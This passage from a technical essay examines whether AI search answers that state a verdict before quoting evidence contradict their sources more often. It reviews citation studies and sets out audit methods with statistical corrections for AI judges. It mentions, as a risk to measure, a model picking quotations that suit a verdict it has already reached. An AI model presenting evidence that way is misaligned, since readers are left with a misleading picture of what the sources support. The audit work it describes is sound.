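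Quoting a line while the whole document stays in the model's input avoids this problem, because the model can still go back to the rest.

### Checking and rewriting a draft

VeriCite itself is a draft-check-rewrite system. For each question it retrieves five passages and works as follows:

1. A model writes a draft with citations. A separate checker tests whether the cited passages support each statement, and the system discards any statement that fails.
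2. The model looks at each passage by itself and says whether it helps to answer the question. If it does, the model writes a short answer from that passage alone, and the checker tests that too.
3. The model combines the surviving statements into a final answer, with the original passages still available.

Qian and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These results are for Llama3-8B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. The citation score (F1) combines the share of statements that the citations support with the share of citations that are relevant.

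| Version | Correct answers | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 38.4% | 69.5 |
| Full VeriCite | 41.6% | 77.7 |
| Without the draft | 39.2% | 73.6 |
| Without reading each passage separately | 38.6% | 75.4 |
| Without the checker | 41.6% | 68.9 |

The checker accounted for the better citations but had almost no effect on the accuracy of the answers. Accuracy improved because the system combined the draft with the separate reading of each passage, and removing either one eliminated most of the gain. The version without a draft, which is closest to an evidence-first design, beat plain prompting by less than one point on accuracy and four points on citations.

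Across all four question sets and five models, VeriCite raised citation scores by 6 to 12 points but changed accuracy by less than one point. Developers who adopt it should expect better-supported answers, but not many more correct ones.

Some of the citation gain could be an artefact of the grading. VeriCite checks statements with a model called TRUE, and the standard citation benchmark also uses TRUE to grade support, according to *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026). VeriCite may therefore remove the same statements that the benchmark would grade as unsupported. The effect probably isn't large, because using a different checker, DeepSeek-R1, gave nearly the same citation score in a test on 200 questions (79.2 against 80.1).

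When Llama3-8B checked its own statements, the score was only 73.0. Self-checking by this small model is a weaker safeguard than checking by a model trained to judge whether evidence supports a statement. VeriCite also doesn't check the final version, so it could miss errors introduced during rewriting.

### Citing during or after writing

A related choice is whether the model adds citations as it writes or a later step attaches them to a finished draft. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods of each type, nearly all with Llama-3.1-8B. They report coverage, the share of the correct citations that appear in the answer, and correctness, which combines precision and recall:

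| Dataset | Coverage, citing during writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing during writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which citing after writing gives more coverage but less precision than citing during writing. In these figures, only FEVER shows this clearly. On ALCE, citing afterwards was better on both coverage and precision.

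The FEVER result is also hard to reconcile with the definitions. Coverage sounds much like recall, and if recall were 27%, correctness could not exceed about 43% even with perfect precision. The paper must calculate the two differently in practice, so the 94% figure should be read with some caution.

Human reviewers also preferred answers where the model added citations afterwards. They judged that 78% of these answers had support for every claim, compared with 69% when the model cited as it wrote. Both approaches often produced invented or illegitimate citations, which reviewers found in 37% of answers when the model cited afterwards and 41% when it cited as it wrote.

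We can learn little about verdict-first answers from this comparison, because in both approaches the model can write a claim before it shows any evidence for it. A citation step that runs afterwards could make a bad verdict look better supported if it only finds a matching page and can't change the text.

### How much of the gain comes from order

Retrieval had by far the largest effect in these studies. For EviOmni's smaller model, adding passages raised accuracy on NQ by 28 points, while replacing those passages with good extracts changed accuracy by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues found that retrieval raised the correctness of citations written during generation from 27% to 77% on FEVER. A developer whose search step often misses the relevant page should fix that before changing the order of the answer's parts.

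The effect of putting evidence first is harder to separate from the effect of extra computation. A model that copies quotes first writes more text before its verdict, and VeriCite makes up to 12 model calls per question (a draft, five relevance checks, up to five short answers and a rewrite), while plain prompting makes one. Any system that read the passages several times might achieve some of VeriCite's accuracy gain on ASQA.

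Training can also improve citations without putting evidence first. In Yu and colleagues' C2-Cite method, each citation still comes after its sentence, but its marker has a numerical representation of the cited document, so it carries some of the document's meaning. The method improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% and correct answers by 17.4% over the best earlier method.

None of these studies ran a fair test of order, which would give one model the same passages and have it quote the same amount of text either before or after its verdict. If the answers contradicted their sources equally often in both cases, the benefit of quoting would come from something other than order.

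### Quotations chosen to fit a verdict

A model can also choose quotations that suit a verdict it has already reached. Models often settle on an answer early in their reasoning, so they may have done so before selecting any quotations, even if the response puts the quotations first. In the first experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the reasoning written before the extract contained the correct answer for 77% of the NQ questions, so the model had probably often worked out its answer before it chose what to quote.

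In the Yo-Yo Ma example, a model already likely to answer "No" could quote only the biography. The quotation would be genuine, so software that searched for it in the source would find it. Asking for lines that support each possible answer makes this selective quoting harder. VeriCite partly guards against it by having the model extract evidence from each passage in a separate call that doesn't include the draft. The model therefore can't choose those extracts to support the draft's verdict, though what it learned in training may still influence its choice.

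Evidence-first text also takes longer to produce and read. One quoted line adds very little time, but a model that quotes generously from ten pages may keep the reader waiting for a simple yes or no. Many readers seem to want the short version. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), a small study of a search engine for social scientists, the findings tended to favour a version with an AI summary of the top five results. Participants seemed to find it less mentally demanding and clicked slightly less. The study compared a summary with no summary, so it doesn't show where the conclusion should go in an answer.

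### What readers do with a verdict and its evidence

The ideal experiment would show people the same answers, some right and some wrong, with the verdict either above or below the evidence. It would measure how often they accepted the wrong answers and how often they checked the answers they were given. No study described here does exactly this, but several come close to parts of it.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested order most directly. They showed 278 people an AI summary of customer reviews before or after four of the reviews, for products such as a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after every new piece of information. The summary moved their ratings by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

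Participants also underestimated the summaries. The summary influenced them more than the reviews did in 27–28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 15.6%.

This shows that a conclusion has more influence when it comes first, but not that it leaves people with worse opinions at the end. Wang and colleagues measured the change in opinion straight after each source, and when the summary and the reviews conflicted, people moved more towards the reviews. In daily life, many people would stop reading before they reached the reviews. There was also no right answer about whether the camera was good, so the study can't measure accuracy.

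Position mattered much less in a larger experiment. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Moving an AI summary from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes towards the summary's stance by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations, and only the larger shift was statistically significant. The move had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. Participants could see the whole page, whereas the product study revealed one source at a time, which may explain part of the difference.

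Advice that arrives late also helps less when it is right. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, an AI recommendation appeared after a delay. About a third of the time, participants had answered the question about blood transfusion and moved on before they saw it. When a wrong recommendation followed a correct answer, 29 answers stayed correct and only two became wrong. But when a correct recommendation followed a wrong answer, 51 answers stayed wrong and 15 became correct. Participants chose whether to answer early, so timing may not explain all of this.

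Other researchers have removed the verdict altogether. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked people to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Some saw the AI's estimate, some saw evidence for and against, some saw both, some could request the evidence, and some had no help. Letting people request evidence without giving them a recommendation did not significantly improve their decisions, and they made little use of the evidence. But in a similar study that Kornowicz cites, people made better decisions without taking longer.

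*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on fact-checking with 961 participants. One version of the system guided people through evidence without giving a verdict, and another gave a verdict with supporting evidence. Both produced large immediate gains in accuracy compared with reading unrelated news. Ten days later, without the system, neither group did better than the news readers on claims they had not seen before.

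People who had done their own searches kept a large advantage. But Churina and colleagues added that group in a later phase, without random assignment, so its members may have differed from the others to begin with. Withholding the verdict left the judgement to people but didn't seem to teach them to check claims.

Some interventions make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. In one-off decisions, these interventions reduced blind acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations did, according to a short review in *AI Watchdog* (2026). But three versions failed to reduce bias in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

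Whether people look at the evidence at all may matter more than where it appears. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found, in a month of browsing data from 900 US adults, that people clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people clicked at least one source 22–28% of the time, but they were taking part in a study and had a question to answer.

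Warren and colleagues put the source documents on the page in click-to-open boxes. Their 208 participants saw an AI verdict on each claim and decided whether to use it or do more research. Participants consistently named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when the system also explained its verdict in words, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak.

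*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers from the AI, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation also made participants less likely to accept a wrong answer, so a wrong answer that visibly contradicts itself may do less harm than one that has a consistent explanation.

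Displaying the model's reasoning has similar risks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that showing the reasoning made people more likely to over-rely on the AI when they had information the AI lacked. This happened even when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. Shortening the reasoning made no real difference.

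Better displays of evidence don't always change behaviour. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that matched each claim in an answer to evidence from research papers made people trust the AI less, but they did not rely on it significantly less.

### Where evidence-first generation is justified

Quoting first is worth its small downside when the relevant line is in a long document, or when an answer depends on exact wording, as with aircraft maintenance manuals. It also makes sense before the model claims that something is absent, as long as the model is allowed to say that it found nothing relevant. For a question that needs facts from several pages, the model should still have access to the full passages while it quotes. Quoting first is less useful for short passages with an obvious answer, and a checker is a better choice when the main concern is unsupported claims.

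The model can write the evidence before the verdict without the reader seeing them in that order. A developer can order the fields of an output schema so that the model fills in "quotations" before "verdict", then display the verdict at the top with the decisive quotation under it. The reader waits slightly longer for the first line. Hidden reasoning can achieve the same thing with less effort, but the developer has less assurance that the model looked for the decisive quotation.

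For ordinary searches, putting the quotation directly under the verdict is probably better than offering only a link, since so few people click. The case for showing evidence first is stronger when someone is meant to use their own judgement, such as a doctor or a fact-checker. An early verdict may sway them more than they realise, though delaying it means they will sometimes ignore good advice.

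## How to audit a system for the problem

A small team can audit a system in two parts. The first measures how often the system's verdicts contradict the sources it cites. Anyone can do this with a public product, because it requires only the answers and the linked pages. The second part changes one thing at a time to test whether answering first causes the contradictions. Most of this work requires control over what goes into the model.

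### Labelling the verdict against its sources

An audit of verdict-first answers should score the opening verdict separately from the other claims:

1. Collect questions that people really ask, including plenty of yes-or-no questions. Save each answer and the text of every page it links to on the same day.
2. Copy out the verdict and rewrite it so that it makes sense alone. "There is no record of his induction" becomes "There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame." Keep any hedges.
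3. Read the rest of the answer and note any statement that can't be true if the verdict is.
4. Compare the verdict with each cited passage separately, and give each pair one of the four labels below.

A person should do the second step rather than an AI. The AI extractor that Xu and colleagues used on AI Overviews missed at least one fact in 62 of the 100 overviews they checked. Doing this step by hand is manageable because each answer has only one main verdict to copy.

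| Label | Rule | Invented passage for the verdict "The museum opened in May 1986" |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The passage establishes the whole verdict | "The museum opened on 11 May 1986" |
| Partly supported | The passage establishes only part of the verdict, or a weaker version | "The museum has been open since 1986" |
| Unsupported | The passage neither establishes nor denies the verdict | A visitor's undated photographs |
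| Contradicted | The passage and the verdict can't both be true | "The museum opened in 1987" |

The scheme adapts one that Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, which had only three levels, full support, partial support and no support. They suggest asking whether the statement would be accurate if it began with "according to the citation".

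If one passage supports the verdict and another contradicts it, the auditor should record both labels, since the answer left out their disagreement. Reading the passages together once also helps, because two of them may establish a point that neither establishes alone.

The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had a median of eight links, so auditing 100 similar answers would take about 800 comparisons, or about 27 hours at two minutes each. A team could do this by hand, but 500 answers would take more than 130 hours and probably require an AI judge.

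### A blind second reading

Anyone who labels a verdict has already seen it, which may influence the label. Thakur and colleagues had people judge whether passages supported statements and compared their labels with GPT-4o's. The labels matched 56% of the time when people worked from scratch and 72% when they saw GPT-4o's label first. The two sets of labels covered different topics, so seeing the label may not explain the whole difference.

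In a blind test, a second reader sees only the question and the cited passages. The reader answers the question, or says that the passages conflict or don't settle it. The team then compares this with the system's verdict:

| Second reader's result | What it suggests | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | The passages are enough to reach the verdict | That the system relied on them |
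| Opposite verdict | The sources probably contradict the verdict | Why the system got it wrong |
| Passages don't settle it | The citations don't support the verdict | That the verdict is false |
| Passages conflict | The system gave one side as settled | Which side is right |

If the second reader is an AI model, it may answer from memory. *InteGround* (2025) found that language models often accepted incomplete evidence as sufficient because they filled the gaps with their own knowledge. One check is to give the model the question without any passages. Another is to edit the passages so that they support the opposite verdict. A model that is relying on them should then change its answer.

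A developer should run the blind test twice, once with the full cited pages and once with only the text the system gave its model. If the full Hall of Fame page leads the reader to "yes" but the model's text leaves the question open, the model never received the decisive line, and putting the verdict last would not have supplied it.

### How far to trust an AI judge

An audit's result can vary several-fold depending on the judge. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic checkers on the same cited answers, and the share of citations they marked as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) found nearly the same range, 3.7% to 18.7%, when three AI judges assessed 11,943 claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had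 made using YouTube videos as sources.

Grok 4.1 Fast was the most lenient of those three judges. On 102 claims that a person had also labelled, it missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged six supported ones. Xu and colleagues used the reasoning version of this model to audit AI Overviews, so their 11.0% failure rate may be somewhat low. Their annotators found only two errors in its labels, and both labels were too lenient.

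Other judges are too strict, and a judge can be good at catching one kind of error and poor at another. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered legal citations to point to the wrong case, or to the wrong page of the right case, and gave them to 14 model configurations. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a report and tested eight AI judges on it.

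| Test | Bad citations or claims caught | Good ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Verma, wrong case | 93–100% | 4–52% |
| Verma, wrong page, court opinions | 37–61% | 4–44% |
| Verma, wrong page, legal briefs | 52–83% | 5–52% |
| Leung and colleagues, altered claims | About 86–100%, depending on the type of error | 18–47% |
| Goo and colleagues, scientific claims | 54–97% | 10–75% |

The wrong-page test is closest to a search answer that links to a page on the right subject without the necessary fact. Models often accepted these citations because the topic matched. Telling them to check the cited page caught 10–28 percentage points more of the errors in court opinions, but also produced more false alarms. (Some of the altered citations may still have been valid, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time.)

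Entailment checkers are smaller models trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Goo and colleagues tested one that caught 97% of unsupported claims but also rejected 75% of supported ones. *InteGround* likewise found these checkers precise but very conservative. When a checker accepts a claim, that is fairly good evidence that the claim is supported, but counting every rejection as an unsupported claim would greatly exaggerate the problem.

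Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a judge notices missing qualifications, which matters when auditing for overstated verdicts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, asked seven models to choose the better of two answers. On a hard set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall, at 76.3%, but chose correctly only 36.7% of the time when the worse answer left out a qualification. GPT-4o-mini was the least accurate overall but scored 51.7% on those questions. There were only 30 such questions, so the ranking is uncertain.

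AI judges seem to do better when the evidence is a short quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people labelled 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations. The AI judge agreed with one of them on 64 pairs and the other on 62, while the two people agreed with each other on 64. Whenever the judge differed from either person, it was stricter.

Using several AI judges is a limited safeguard. Judges trained on similar data can make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. *L-MARS* (2025), a study of a legal question-answering system, found fairly good agreement between two AI judges from different companies, but a blinded human check fell below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority vote of six AI judges was wrong on 19% of items in a hallucination-detection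 test.

A person should check every verdict that an AI judge marks as contradicted, every verdict on which the judges disagree, and a random sample of those that all the judges accept. Human review is particularly important for the disputed verdicts. Leung and colleagues used models to draft their reference labels, and when those models disagreed about factual support, each matched the final human label only 43–67% of the time.

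Human labels need checking too. Thakur and colleagues asked an independent person to reassess 537 pairs, and that person agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original human judge. Two people should label at least part of any sample and discuss their disagreements.

### Correcting the judge's count

A team that knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake can correct the total. Let $\theta$ be the true share of bad claims and $p$ the share that the judge flags. Sensitivity, $S_e$, is the share of bad claims that the judge flags, and specificity, $S_p$, is the share of good claims that it accepts. The flagged claims are the bad ones it catches plus the good ones it wrongly flags:

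$$p = S_e\,\theta + (1-S_p)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for AI judges:

$$\theta = \frac{p+S_p-1}{S_e+S_p-1}$$

As an invented example, suppose a judge has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity and flags 11% of claims. The corrected rate is

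$$\theta = \frac{0.11+0.95-1}{0.85+0.95-1} = \frac{0.06}{0.80} = 7.5\%$$

Out of 1,000 claims, 75 would be bad and the judge would catch about 64 of them. It would also flag about 46 of the 925 good claims, so more than 40% of its flags would be false alarms, even though it accepts 95% of good claims.

When bad claims are rare, a small error in the judge's specificity changes the corrected rate a lot, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also shows. If the judge's true specificity were 90%, the corrected rate would be 1.3% instead of 7.5%. Lowering only the sensitivity by ten points would raise the rate from 7.5% to 8.6%.

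The team has to estimate both error rates from claims that people have labelled. If it labels $m_1$ bad claims and $m_0$ good ones, and the judge then assesses $n$ new claims, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{S_e+S_p-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{S_p(1-S_p)}{m_0}+\theta^2\,\frac{S_e(1-S_e)}{m_1}}$$

With 1,000 new claims and 100 good and 100 bad labelled claims, the 95% margin in the invented example is about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, which is large for an estimate of 7.5%. Labelling 180 good and 20 bad claims instead would reduce the margin to about 4.6 points for the same amount of work. Lee and colleagues give a method for choosing this split and a slightly more careful interval.

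The formula assumes that claims are independent, but claims from the same answer tend to fail together. If the team scores more than one claim per answer, it should estimate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole papers 10,000 times and varied the judge's estimated error rates each time.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a poor judge, one whose sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator approaches zero. A judge that flags almost nothing may be missing the errors, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out about automated checks on customer-service-style agents.

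A checker's error rates on one dataset may not apply to another. All but one of the checkers that Goo and colleagues tested wrongly rejected at least half of the supported claims in their scientific test set. If those rates had held for the answers under audit, these checkers would have flagged at least half of the citations, however many were actually unsupported, but none flagged more than about 18%. The team therefore needs to label claims from the system it is auditing.

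A simpler method is to have people check random samples of the claims the judge flagged and the claims it accepted. Suppose 58% of the flagged claims and 1.3% of the accepted ones are actually bad. The estimated overall rate is then $0.11 \times 0.58 + 0.89 \times 0.013$, or about 7.5%. This avoids estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity, but measuring a 1.3% error rate among accepted claims takes a large sample.

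### Varying order and hidden reasoning

To find out whether answering first causes contradictions, the team should give the model the same questions and passages in four conditions. Both formats should ask for a verdict and the same number of quotations, so that only their order differs. These contradiction rates are invented:

| | Verdict first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning off | 12% | 7% |
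| Hidden reasoning on | 5% | 5% |

In this example, changing the order helps by five points with hidden reasoning off and not at all with it on, as expected if limited computation is the cause. If the order mattered in both rows, hidden reasoning would not be replacing the written evidence. If hidden reasoning helped equally in both columns, the model would benefit from extra computation, but its answer order would not be causing the problem.

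If order makes no difference in either row, premise 4 is probably false for this model on these questions. The result wouldn't rule out an effect on harder questions or one too small for the test to detect.

The team can't switch off hidden reasoning in some models, so it may have to compare the lowest and highest effort settings instead. It should also check whether the model actually reasoned.

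The judge should see only the extracted verdict and the passages, because it might be more lenient toward an answer that displays quotations. Even if the judge treats both formats alike, its errors will make the difference between them look smaller. With the error rates in the earlier example, a true gap of five points would appear as a gap of four.

Because both formats answer the same questions, the team should compare them question by question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are 500 questions. The model gets 40 right only in the evidence-first format and 15 right only in the verdict-first format. The difference in accuracy is

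$$\frac{40-15}{500} = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

McNemar's test asks whether a split this uneven could easily arise by chance. It ignores the 445 questions on which both formats were right or both were wrong, since they don't favour either. If order made no difference, the other 55 should divide about evenly. With $b = 40$ and $c = 15$, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{25^2}{55} \approx 11.4$$

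This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 8 percentage points. If both formats had got the same 380 questions right, evidence-first would score 84% and verdict-first 79%. A test that treated these as scores on two unrelated sets of questions would give a much weaker p-value of about 0.04.

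A significant result shows that changing the format affected accuracy on these questions, but the same change may not reduce contradictions in a live product, where the search step may return worse passages.

The team should also run one format twice, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If 50 verdicts change between identical runs, many of the 55 differences between formats may also be random, although random changes should not favour either format.

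A team that finds no difference should state the smallest effect it could have detected, as Khan and Bhuyan did. With 500 questions and differing results on about 55 of them, that would be about four percentage points.

### Reversing the decisive passage

The next test checks whether the verdict depends on the evidence. The team takes a question that one passage settles, edits the passage to support the opposite answer, and asks the question again. For the question about Yo-Yo Ma, the team would remove his name from the full list of inductees, and the verdict should change from yes to no.

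Li, Shi and Li (2026) describe a good procedure to follow in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They replaced the correct answer throughout the relevant passages with a false one of the same type, such as another birthplace. They then kept a pair of passages only if a separate model could find the intended answer in each version. This check matters because a careless edit may leave the original answer in a title or imply it elsewhere.

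If the verdict follows the edited passage in both formats, the model is using the evidence, and contradictions in the live system are more likely to come from missing text or poor links. If it follows the passage more often in the evidence-first format, the order affects how well the model uses the passage. If it rarely follows the passage in either format, the model is probably relying on what it learned in training.

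A model may have good reason to distrust a false passage, so the team should make its edits plausible and separately record answers that warn the reader about a conflict. It should also include questions where the original passage corrects something the model gets wrong from memory.

Li and colleagues added a second step to separate the influence of the passage from that of the reasoning the model has already written. They saved the reasoning the model wrote for each version of the passage, then paired it with the other version. If Boston is in the reasoning and Chicago is in the passage, the final verdict shows which one the model followed.

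The result depended heavily on how the model received the reasoning and the passage. On HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage in 24.0% of conflicts when it continued from its own saved reasoning, but in 78.0% when a separate request supplied the same reasoning as ordinary text, followed by the passage. Removing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.7 points in both cases, so a test that only deleted the reasoning would not have revealed this difference.

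In two of the three models tested, much of the gap came from the order of the input. The verdict followed the passage less often, by up to 36.6 points, when the passage came before the reasoning instead of after it. A team testing output order should therefore keep the input order fixed and report it.

If the model follows old reasoning over new evidence, telling it to check its work may not help. Qwen3-14B followed the current passage in 14.1% of conflicts without such an instruction and 12.9% with it. Making the model reason again from the current passage raised the figure to 86.6%.

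A team with full access to the hidden reasoning can also force the model to answer at several points along it, and note where the reasoning first mentions the decisive passage. If the answer is wrong before that point and stays wrong afterwards, the model had the evidence but failed to use it. If the last forced answer is right but the displayed verdict is wrong, the error arose while the model was writing the reply.

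### What an outsider can run

An outsider's options depend on whether the system is a finished product, a closed model available through an API (an interface for other software), or an open model:

| Test | Public search product | Closed model through an API | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the verdict with the answer's body and cited pages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blind second reading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
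| Vary output order with fixed passages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vary hidden reasoning | Rarely | Sometimes | If the model supports it |
| Reverse the decisive passage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Record answer trajectories | No | Rarely | Yes |

An outsider can audit a system without access to its internal workings, as Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello did. They collected claims and the videos cited for them, made their own transcripts of the videos, and checked the claims against the transcripts. They could establish that a video didn't support a claim, but not what information the system had taken from the video.

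An outsider can also ask a public search product to put its evidence first, but the new wording may change which pages it retrieves. Testing the model through an API avoids this problem because the tester supplies the passages, but the results then describe the model, not the search product built on it. Xu and colleagues note that AI Overviews use a custom version of Gemini, so a test of a public Gemini model may not apply to them.

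Cost is less of an obstacle than access. Khan and Bhuyan ran their planting tests on four open 7-billion-parameter models using only free online computing, and scored more than 36,000 results.

Someone with access only to the finished product could compare contradiction rates between answers that open with a verdict and those that don't. This would be weak evidence about the cause, because the system may open with a verdict more often when the question is easy. Even if verdict-first answers had fewer contradictions, putting the verdict first could still be making contradictions more likely.
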